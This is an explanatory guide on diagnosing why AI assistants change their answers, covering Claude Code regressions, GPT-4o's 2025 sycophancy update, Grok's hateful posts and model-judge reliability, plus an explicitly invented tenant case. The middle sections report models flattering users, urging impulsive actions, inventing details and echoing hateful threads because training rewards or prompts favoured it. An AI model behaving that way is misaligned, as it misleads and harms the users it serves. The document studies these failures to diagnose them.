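Some of the other evidence is weaker. A script that caught phrases like "should I continue?" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but Vanik added its phrases in response to particular incidents, so it probably wasn't checking for them earlier. The analysis also suggests that reasoning had begun to vary with the load on Anthropic's servers, because the ratio between the best and worst hours of the day rose from 2.6 to 8.8. But the best hour had only 13 samples, and without the two hours that had 50 samples or fewer,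 the ratio is 2.6 again.

Vanik also ran more sessions at once in March (ten or more, across ten projects) than in February (one to three). The increase came too late to explain the drop in mid-February, but it makes the March figures hard to compare with the earlier ones.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the setting only hid the reasoning from view and did not reduce it. He named two other changes. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 on February 9. It had also lowered the default effort to medium on March 3, a date Anthropic later gave as March 4. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a decline in February. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week after February 9, which fits fairly well, but they had also fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 before that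 date, so the ratio varies for other reasons too.

Cherny's reply was more useful than a denial because it listed the settings that reverse each change. A user could compare results on the same saved tasks with reasoning visible or hidden, adaptive thinking on or off, and effort set to medium or high. Neither side published such a comparison.

In a follow-up, Cherny, again posting as bcherny, described five transcripts that another user had sent. Every request had used high effort, so the new default wasn't the cause. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested a fixed reasoning budget as a workaround while the company investigated. Five transcripts aren't enough to establish that the missing reasoning caused the inventions, but they are a good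 reason to log the amount of reasoning in each turn as well as the setting.

### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the Claude Code faults

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three product changes and reported that the API was unaffected.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | The model seemed less intelligent |
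| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Worse code |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users' symptoms varied with when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Early on, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation, and neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

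Anthropic had lowered the default effort on purpose, because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, lower effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Those results may have been accurate without measuring what mattered to people with hard tasks. Anthropic announced the change in the product and made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. After more complaints, it restored high effort.

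A bug deleted the model's reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model's reasons for earlier edits remain available in later turns. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour or more, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program cleared the current turn's reasoning too.

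A tester could reproduce this only by leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it. Most automated tests probably finish much sooner. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff who tried the public version therefore missed it too. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

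Each deletion changed the start of the conversation, so the service could no longer reuse its stored calculations. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster. Checking whether reports of this problem came from the same sessions as reports of forgetfulness could have helped connect two symptoms that seemed unrelated.

None of the three changes was in effect before March 4 or between April 10 and 16, so they can't have caused the February decline in Vanik's logs or affected a reply from April 12. But the fix for the deleted reasoning came in a new version of the program, so a user who hadn't updated may have had the bug for longer.

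### Removing system prompt lines one at a time

An instruction in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed different lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction.

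The evidence for that drop is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or evaluations. With 1,000 tasks and a success rate near 80 per cent, chance alone would produce a drop of at least 3 points about one time in twenty, and running a broad set of evaluations makes it more likely that at least one will show such a drop. Chance is a less likely explanation given that two models showed matching results. Removing the line also took little effort, so there was little reason to wait for stronger proof.

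Anthropic adds that the instruction caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. Removing a line from the full prompt can reveal that kind of damage, which testing the line alone might miss.

xAI had used the same method in July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Elon Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company's later statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, gives a more specific cause. An update late on July 7 had brought a set of obsolete instructions back into use for 16 hours. By removing parts of the instructions and running other experiments, xAI identified three lines that mattered. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context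 of the post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. That would explain both Musk's observation and why the behavior started suddenly. xAI published no counts and did not say whether any of the lines was enough on its own to cause it. The instructions were obsolete, so an engineer who read only the intended prompt would not have found them.

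Grok 4's searches revealed the cause of another Grok incident that month. When users asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's views first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt after explaining that the model had inferred it should agree with the company or its owner. Replacing the search results in a replay would have shown whether Musk's posts affected the answer, but not why the model searched for them.

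### Changes that came from training

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and users soon found the model far too agreeable. It flattered them, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without each change, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

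OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version, but if users tend to rate agreeable replies highly, a test based on their ratings will favour sycophancy, just as the training did. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision.

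The company had also seen cases in which the product's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory generally increased it. A user who turned memory off and saw less flattery might therefore have blamed memory alone, although the same saved entries may have had little effect before the update.

Answers from that week are difficult to compare because, within six days, a user could have had the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. The release began on April 24 and took two days. Late on April 27 OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, and it admits that its release notes said too little about it.

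A year later, OpenAI traced a harmless habit to its source in much more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff looked for the users who saw the word most. Users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 per cent of all replies but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per reply for them as for other users.

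The Nerdy personality had its own system prompt, which was an obvious possible cause. But goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so staff suspected training as well. They compared replies to the same training tasks with and without creature words, and found that the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for replies with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. They also found that the habit grew during training at nearly the same relative rate in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Removing the prompt would have reduced mentions of goblins but not eliminated them, because training had already spread the habit to other replies.

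### Matching symptoms to causes

Some patterns in these incidents are specific enough to suggest what to test first.

| Pattern | Cause in these incidents | First test |
|---|---|---|
| A few users get one bad reply after another, others none | Persistent misrouting | New session; another platform |
| Foreign characters or a sudden change of language | Faulty token selection | Count them in replays before and after the suspected date |
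| Forgetfulness after a break | Deleted reasoning | Same task with and without the idle hour |
| Accuracy falls with each summary | Compaction | Restate the facts in a new session |
| Less reading and checking in new sessions too | Less reasoning | Fix the effort and reasoning budget |
| The app gets worse but the API doesn't | A product setting or system prompt | Send the app's recorded context through the API, then remove lines |
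| Many users notice the same new tone on many subjects | Training, or a new system prompt | Same prompt on the old and new versions |

The same symptom can have different causes. Anthropic and OpenAI both saw replies slip into another language. A faulty server configuration caused this in one case, and the code that restricts the choice of tokens caused it in the other. An outsider can tell from the symptom that token selection went wrong, but only the provider can find the faulty component.

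Forgetfulness can also come from either compaction or deleted reasoning, since both remove text that the model needs. The user can tell them apart by leaving a short conversation idle for over an hour, then continuing it. If the model forgets things while the conversation is still too short to need a summary, compaction isn't the cause. If it forgets only in long conversations, with or without a break, compaction is the more likely cause.

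## Judging which answer is better supported

An investigator who has traced a change to an objection, a memory entry or a faulty server still has to find out which answer is right. Knowing the cause rarely settles this, because pressure can move a model towards the truth as well as away from it. A model that keeps its answer may also be wrong. When GPT-4o answered multiple-choice safety questions wrongly, Tan and colleagues gave it three rounds of arguments for the correct option, and it corrected only 26 per cent of those answers.

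### Turning the answers into claims

"Yes" and "no" are too vague to check, so the investigator should rewrite each answer as a claim that a source or calculation could contradict. In the medicines example, the old answer might become "A healthy adult can take the usual doses of both medicines on the same day without a harmful interaction." The new one might become "Taking both medicines raises the risk of serious bleeding, even at the usual doses."

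Each claim also needs a date and a scope. For medicines, the scope includes the doses, the length of treatment, the patient's age and other medical conditions, and the country whose guidance applies. If the manufacturer revised the label on Wednesday, Monday's "yes" and Friday's "no" may both have matched the guidance at the time.

Writing the claims out often shows that both could be wrong or both could be right. For example, both are wrong if the medicines are safe only when the patient takes them several hours apart. If the first reply was about adults in general and the second was about this user, who had mentioned a kidney problem in between, both may be right, and the investigator has to find out which question the user meant to ask.

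The evidence should come from outside the conversation. A page the model cited is useful only if someone opens it and finds the claim there. Two websites that copied the same leaflet count as one source. For the medicines, the best evidence is the current official product information, or a pharmacist who knows the patient's details but hasn't seen the model's answers.

A single search that finds no interaction is weak support for the answer "safe", because a search can miss something that exists. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of programs that check whether citations are real, compares two rules for calling a reference fake. A program that called a reference fake whenever any one database had no match wrongly flagged 73 per cent of real references. Requiring several databases to agree that the reference was missing reduced this to 5 per cent, but the program then missed fakes that used a real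 paper's title. These figures come from a simplified title search, so the gap between the rules is more reliable than the exact rates. Some lookups also fail because a database is unavailable.

If the answers differ over a calculation, somebody should redo it. If they differ over code, the investigator can run both versions on the same tests. The investigator should write those tests from the specification before reading either version, because a test modelled on one answer tends to favour it.

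### Comparing the answers blind

A reviewer who knows which answer came first, or which one the user wanted, may lean towards it. So the investigator should label the answers A and B in random order, leave out the conversation, and delete phrases such as "You're right, I apologise". The reviewer should also be able to choose "both wrong", "both right under different readings" or "can't tell".

If the reviewer is a language model, it should see the answers side by side in a new session. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions where another model had given a different answer. They either presented the other model's answer and reasoning as a user's rebuttal, or placed them next to the original answer and asked which was more accurate. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5 per cent of its right answers after the rebuttal and 13.4 per cent in the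 side-by-side comparison. However, it also corrected fewer of its wrong answers in the comparison, 39.7 per cent against 49.0 per cent after the rebuttal.

Kim and Khashabi scored each way of presenting a disagreement by taking the share of wrong answers that models corrected and subtracting the share of right answers that they abandoned. The side-by-side comparison scored highest, at 24.6 points, and the full rebuttal scored 21.1. A bare "The answer should be C" changed 84.5 per cent of all answers but scored only 17.1. Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model start a new session and present the disagreement as an evaluation.

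That advice is sensible, but the models were still poor judges. About half of the original answers were right, so a score of 24.6 means the models picked the right answer roughly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4o-mini switched away from more right answers in the comparison than after the rebuttal. One of the two answers was always correct, so the experiment didn't test whether models can detect when both are wrong.

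### How much a challenge should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a user's message should shift confidence in an answer. Suppose that exactly one of the two answers is right, and the old one has a probability of 0.8 before the user objects. The user would propose the rival with probability 0.6 if the rival were true, and with probability 0.15 if the old answer were true. After the user proposes it, the probability of the old answer is

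(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5

The two answers are now equally likely. The message was four times as probable if the other answer was true, which cancels the old answer's four-to-one lead.

If a user would ask "Are you sure?" equally often whether the answer was right or wrong, the question gives no reason to change the answer, although it may be a good reason to check the working. Suppose the answer has a 0.8 probability of being right, and the user would ask with a probability of 0.3 either way. After the question, the probability that the answer is right is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06), which is still 0.8.

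The starting probability should come from the model's record on similar questions with known answers. The other two numbers depend on the user. If a pharmacist would propose the rival answer with probability 0.6 when it is true but only 0.02 when it is false, the probability of the old answer falls to 12 per cent. Repeating an objection adds almost no evidence, because people are likely to repeat a position they have taken whether or not it is right.

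The model's reaction can also provide some evidence about which answer is correct. On Tan and colleagues' academic questions, GPT-4o accepted 85 per cent of correct proposals and 51 per cent of misleading ones. At those rates, its agreement would raise the probability that a rival answer is correct from 50 to about 63 per cent, and its refusal would lower it to about 23 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly everything, so its agreement would barely change the probability. These rates are averages after three rounds of persuasion and won't fit every conversation, but they show that a model's concession may be weak evidence.

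The calculation should usually include the possibility that both answers are wrong. Suppose the old answer starts with a probability of 70 per cent, and the rival and "neither" with 15 per cent each. Suppose also that a user would propose the rival 30 per cent of the time if neither answer were true. After the message, the old answer is still the most likely at 44 per cent, compared with 38 for the rival and 19 for "neither", but it is probably wrong.

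A good outside source can outweigh all of this. Suppose a reference lists 95 per cent of dangerous combinations and wrongly lists 2 per cent of safe ones. If "safe" and "unsafe" start out equally likely, finding the combination listed raises the probability of "unsafe" to 98 per cent.

### Asking the model to check itself

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without any new information. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested this on 29 open models, using yes-or-no reading questions, arithmetic word problems and questions about cause and effect. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 that used reading questions.

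An investigator with two conflicting answers needs to know how often a change was an improvement. Zhang's counts give the following shares:

| Model and task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Share of these changes that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 381 | 44 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 130 | 44 | 75% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 96 | 40 | 71% |
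| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 122 | 159 | 43% |

Llama-3.1-8B started with only 17 per cent of its arithmetic answers right, so it had many more mistakes to correct than right answers to lose. Llama-3.1-70B started with 89 per cent of its reading answers right, and its second answer was more often worse than better. Zhang used different prompts and length limits for different models, so we can't use the table to rank them. It does show that a reconsidered answer isn't necessarily better than the first.

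The wording of the request also matters. Zhang tried five instructions on the reading questions with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. When encouraged more strongly to switch, the models abandoned more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

A model that confirms its answer may only be repeating an error it can't find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a study in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. The stronger models' errors were deeper and harder to correct.

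Tran examined such persistent errors directly. Of the trivia questions used to compare user messages, Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 wrongly both at first and after one re-ask. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two, and a fresh chat corrected none. In four further sets of 61 to 230 persistent errors, each from a different model, a fresh chat corrected at most 5 per cent.

The fresh-chat result is not very surprising, because Tran used greedy decoding and a fresh chat repeats the question under nearly the same conditions, so the model should usually give the same answer. Sampling at a higher temperature might occasionally have produced the right answer, but nothing would have distinguished it from the wrong ones. Tran also didn't ask the models to reason step by step, which might have corrected some of the errors.

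Tran then let the model abstain if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94 per cent of the persistent errors, but also on 62 per cent of the answers that had been right both times. Abstention was only about 1.5 times as common for the persistent errors as for the correct answers, so it is weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

When Tran supplied the correct answer, the model adopted it for 75 to 95 per cent of the 81 errors, depending on the wording. This shows that the errors were reversible, but it doesn't help an investigator who doesn't yet know the correct answer.

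### Evidence that repairs or harms answers

Tran also tested whether retrieved evidence could correct persistent errors in four models. The BM25 search formula ranked sentences from documents about each question by the words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. Tran added one sentence to the conversation and asked again.

| Sentence added | Persistent errors corrected |
|---|---|
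| Top-ranked sentence | 22–27% |
| Highest-ranked sentence containing the correct answer | 67–76% |
| Highest-ranked sentence without it | 2–12% |

The top-ranked sentence did fairly badly because it usually lacked the answer. When Tran added sentences without the answer to conversations in which the model had been right twice, the model abandoned between 22 and 70 per cent of its right answers, depending on which model was tested. A genuine passage on the right subject can therefore still make the answer worse.

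These results don't show that the models weighed the evidence. The models had also adopted wrong answers that a user named, so a sentence naming a wrong answer might have been just as persuasive. Checking for the correct answer works only if somebody already knows it. When Tran instead kept passages that contained the model's own answer, only 2 to 12 per cent of errors were corrected.

Pasting a passage into the chat and asking again is a poor test of the medicines claims, because a passage that supports neither claim might still change the answer. For example, a leaflet that warns against alcohol but doesn't mention the second medicine might change "yes" to "no". The investigator should read the passage and decide whether it supports either claim.

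### What confidence measures can show

People often use a model's confidence to choose between its answers, but several different quantities go by that name. Tran measured four of them in the same conversations:

- Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is.
- Sequence likelihood measures how probable the answer's tokens were. It is exp[(1/n) Σ log pᵢ], where pᵢ is the probability of token *i* and *n* is the number of tokens.
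- A frozen probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Tran trained it to separate right first answers from wrong ones, then left it unchanged for later turns.
- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false.

The table shows how the averages changed for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | After a re-ask | After an objection with a wrong answer | After an objection with the correct answer |
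|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Sequence likelihood | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Frozen probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

After the correct answer, accuracy rose from about 60 to 85 per cent, while stated confidence fell. After a re-ask, stated confidence fell and likelihood rose, but accuracy hardly changed. The exact pattern is specific to this model, but the measures also disagreed in the other models Tran tested.

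Stated confidence is the only confidence measure available for many closed models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model chose whether to give its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

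Kumaran scored the predictions by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used to compare tests for model changes. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 again means guessing. In four models that answered without long reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, and probabilities computed from the answer tokens had one between 0.62 and 0.80. On one test, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98 per cent of its answers, which made its stated confidence useless there. Stated confidence may help predict whether a model will stand by its answer, but it is much less useful for predicting whether the answer is true.

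Sequence likelihood is more useful for a first answer than for one given under pressure. In Tran's data, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63 after users proposed a wrong answer. Likelihood can rise simply because the model is repeating itself or copying words from the user's message.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, found a similar problem using expected calibration error. They grouped answers by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is 90 per cent confident in a group of answers but 70 per cent of them are right, the gap is 20 points. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the error rose from 6 to 26 points after one persuasive message, mostly because the model became overconfident. Across three sets of questions, the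 answer had changed from right to wrong in 24 per cent of the conversations in which likelihood rose.

The frozen probe requires access to the model's internals and can still be misleading. For Qwen2.5-7B, its score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it adopted the right one, so Tran interprets the score as a sign of persistence. On questions the probe hadn't seen in training, the rise for persistent errors was still clear in only two of the six models.

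P(True) did best after misleading objections, with an AUROC of 0.85 before them and 0.86 after. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced a right answer with a wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85, so the model assigned a low probability to its new answer being true. A developer with access to log probabilities could run this check on both answers. The evidence comes from one small model and 195 trivia questions, so a low value is only a reason to look for outside evidence.

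### Votes and model judges

Asking several models seems like a way to get independent opinions, but models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how one statement relates to another, such as whether it follows from it. For the correct label, Kohli used the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

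n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the main test, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. In two other tests, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

A panel still has some value. The average judge in the main test was right on about 67.5 per cent of items, and the best judge differed between tests, so an investigator who picks one model may not pick the best. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. Their agreement is good evidence, but far weaker than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

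*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5 per cent.

Adding more models to a panel can't fix a misconception they share. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as a panel grows very large, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the share of questions on which a common factor makes each model more likely to be wrong than right. If that share is 8 per cent, the majority of a very large panel will be wrong on about 8 per cent of questions.

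*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for voting across different models. Models that are right give the same answer, while unrelated mistakes are spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer can win without a majority. This works best when a question has many possible wrong answers, as in mathematics. On a yes-or-no question about two medicines, every mistaken model gives the same wrong answer. The paper also describes a "shared-error floor", the chance that all the models agree on one wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect.

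A simple majority may also be the wrong rule when one mistake is worse than the other. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models to choose voting thresholds based on how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly calling the medicines safe is much worse than wrongly calling them unsafe, an investigator might accept "safe" only when nearly every judge agrees. The judges could still all be wrong if they share a misconception.

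*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning behind rival answers when errors are correlated. An investigator can do this by finding the first step on which the two replies disagree. If they disagree about whether the second medicine thins the blood, that fact is easier to look up than the whole question. Checking it may not be enough to decide between the answers, since the reply with the right fact can still contain a later mistake.

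### When evidence is thin or the question is about values

Sometimes the available sources don't settle the question. The investigator should then report that neither answer is established and say what evidence would decide between them. The user may still have to act, and the safer choice depends on the costs of being wrong. If *p* is the probability that the combination is dangerous, *L* the harm from taking a dangerous combination and *l* the harm from avoiding a safe one, avoiding it is better when

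p > l / (l + L)

If the harm from taking an unsafe combination (*L*) is 19 times the harm from needlessly avoiding a safe one (*l*), the user should avoid the combination when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 5 per cent. When the two answers are equally likely, the user should therefore wait until a pharmacist has checked it, although this doesn't show that "unsafe" was the right answer. Missing an essential medicine can also be dangerous, which makes *l* larger and raises the threshold.

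Some answers depend on a person's values, so no source can confirm them. Suppose a patient asks a model whether a treatment that may add three months of life is worth constant nausea. The model says yes, then says no after the patient explains that comfort matters more to them. The investigator can check the three months and the risk of nausea, but the patient has to decide how to weigh them. The new answer may suit the patient better because it takes their preference into account. If the patient had written only "I think that's wrong", the model would have had no such reason to change.

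Benchmarks can hide this difference. When He and colleagues tested how models respond to repeated challenges, they included opinion questions and counted each model's first answer as correct. A fall in "accuracy" on those questions shows that the model changed its answer, but not that the new answer was worse.

Factual questions can divide people too. Kohli deliberately included items on which the 100 people disagreed, and a majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. If careful reviewers split 55 to 45 over which answer is right, the investigator should first ask them how they understood the question. If they understood it differently, the report should answer each reading separately. If they agree on the facts but weigh them differently, the report should describe that disagreement and leave the choice to the people the decision affects.

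## A worked diagnosis with more than one cause

The following case and its counts are invented. A woman who rents a flat in Florida uses a chat assistant for tenants. The company that offers it builds it on another firm's model and places each tenant's lease in the context. On September 8, 2026, she asks how much notice her lease requires before she moves out, and the assistant says 60 days. On September 15 she asks again in a new session, and it says 30. She complains to the company.

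Her lease ends on November 30, so 60 days' notice is due by October 1 and 30 days' notice by October 31. The engineer who takes her complaint first tells her to treat October 1 as her deadline until someone has read the lease. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for engineers who keep large computer systems running, also recommends limiting the harm first and preserving the evidence while doing so. So the engineer copies the tenant's memory entries without correcting any of them yet.

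### The order of the tests

Google recommends testing the most likely causes first, taking each test's risks into account, and choosing tests that rule something out whatever the result. The engineer also considers the resources each test needs and how soon the evidence might disappear.

| Step | Cost | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two logged contexts | Under an hour | Which causes are still possible |
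| Replay both contexts | 40 requests | Whether chance is enough |
| Replay the two missing combinations of model and memory | 40 requests | Whether one change is responsible, or both |
| Correct the suspect entry and replay | 20 requests | Whether the correction works |
| Read the lease and the law | Under an hour | Which answer is right |

The logs rule out most of the possible causes. The tenant typed the same words both times, as the first message of a session, so the change can't have come from an objection or an earlier turn. The lease text, the system prompt and the settings were also the same. Two things differed. On September 10 the company switched to a newer snapshot of the model. On September 11 the tenant asked about her brother, who rents month to month, and the product saved the entry "User rents month to month".

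Google says recent changes are a good place to start looking, but an engineer who noticed the update first might have stopped there. The logs also record which model wrote each reply. The engineer checks this in every replay, because on some services a memory entry can change which model replies. According to Anthropic, the safety checks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover memory as well as the user's message, and they can pass a request to a less capable model.

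The engineer then replays both contexts through the API, because tests in the tenant's own account could save new entries. The model answers "30 days" in 1 of 20 replays of the old context and 17 of 20 replays of the new one. The interval for the difference runs from 52 to 91 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. If both contexts had produced a similar mix of answers, the engineer could have ended the diagnosis there.

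### Varying memory and model together

The two remaining combinations are the old model with the entry and the new model without it. Testing them as well makes this a full factorial test, which covers every combination. A colleague sorts the replies without knowing which combination produced them. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) used similar blind scoring in a test of two models in two surrounding systems, but with three outputs per combination, that test could detect only a very large effect.

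| "30 days" replies out of 20 | Without the entry | With the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 2 |
| New model | 3 | 17 |

The entry adds 5 points on the old model and 70 on the new one. The update adds 10 points without the entry and 75 with it. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. Of the whole rise of 80 points, the entry alone accounts for 5 and the update alone for 10. The rest appears only when both are present:

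17 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 13 replies out of 20, or 65 points

An interval for this joint part, built from the four Wilson intervals, runs from 29 to 89 points.

Removing the entry lowers the rate by 70 points, and restoring the old model lowers it by 75. These add up to 145 points, far more than the total rise of 80, because both removals take away the same 65 points. It would be wrong to report that memory caused 88 per cent of the change (70 out of 80), because the same calculation would attribute 94 per cent to the update.

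Real models differ enough in how they use context to make this pattern plausible. In the memory tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of a helpful memory less than half as often as GPT-4o, so old entries could suddenly start to matter when a product moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. The effect of an update can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. With one prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7 per cent of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly. With a second prompt, this share was much higher in nearly all the model families tested.

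### What testing one change at a time would miss

Suppose the engineer had started from the September 8 context, added the entry, taken it out and then switched to the new model. The counts would have been 1, 2 and 3. Both changes would have looked harmless, and the engineer might have blamed chance or looked for a third cause that didn't exist.

Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, uses rabbits to illustrate how testing one factor at a time can miss a joint effect. An empty hutch, a doe alone and a buck alone each produce no young, but a doe and a buck together produce eight. In Box's industrial example, engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF varied three features of a bearing together and found that changing two of them jointly made it last five times as long. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades, and Box suggests that one-at-a-time testing had hidden the improvement.

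Starting from the September 15 context leads to a different mistake. An engineer who removes the entry sees the count fall from 17 to 3 and blames memory. A colleague who restores the old model sees it fall from 17 to 2 and blames the update. Both have sound data and both have found something the new answer needed, but each would report a single cause. (With two passages that are each sufficient, the opposite happens, and removing either one changes nothing.)

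Box also mentions a claim that interactions can be "transformed away" by measuring on another scale. If the two effects added in log-odds, the new model with the entry would give "30 days" in about 5 of 20 replies, well short of 17. But three of the counts are so close to zero that the evidence for an interaction on that scale is borderline, and confirming it would take more replays. Percentage points are more useful for this complaint because they show how often the tenant would get each answer.

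### When there are more than two changes

A third change would mean eight combinations and 160 replays, and a fourth would mean 16 combinations and 320 replays. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four additions to a coding agent by running only eight of the 16 combinations. They chose the eight so that no addition's average effect was mixed up with the interaction between any two additions.

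A half set like this takes fewer runs, but you can't tell the interaction of one pair of additions from the interaction of the other two. If the result suggests that memory and the model act together, the real pair might be the system prompt and the search tool. A half set is good for finding possible causes, which then need a full test of their own.

The analysis also has to look for interactions. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, tested all 32 combinations of two system prompts and four manipulative styles of user message, each either present or absent. They found that some effects changed direction from one model to another. But their main formula included only interactions between the system prompt and each style, so it could miss effects that appear only when two styles are used together.

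### When to stop

Before each further test, the engineer writes down what each possible result would change. If no result would change the finding or what anyone does next, the test isn't worth running.

Testing a corrected entry satisfies this rule, because the company needs to know whether the correction works. The engineer changes the entry to "User's brother rents month to month" and replays the question on the new model. "30 days" appears in 2 of 20 replies, so the false statement about the tenant mattered, not just the words "month to month".

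The engineer doesn't need to find out why the new model relies on the entry, since the company would correct the entry anyway. Whether the update also caused the error in the entry could matter to other tenants. The product saved the entry the day after the update, so the new model may have written it, and the old model might have distinguished the brother from the sister. In that case, the update contributed to both the error and the new model's reliance on it. The engineer could test this by running the extraction step on the September 11 conversation with both models. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends recording how a system built its memories, including the model and prompt, because these details help explain later failures.

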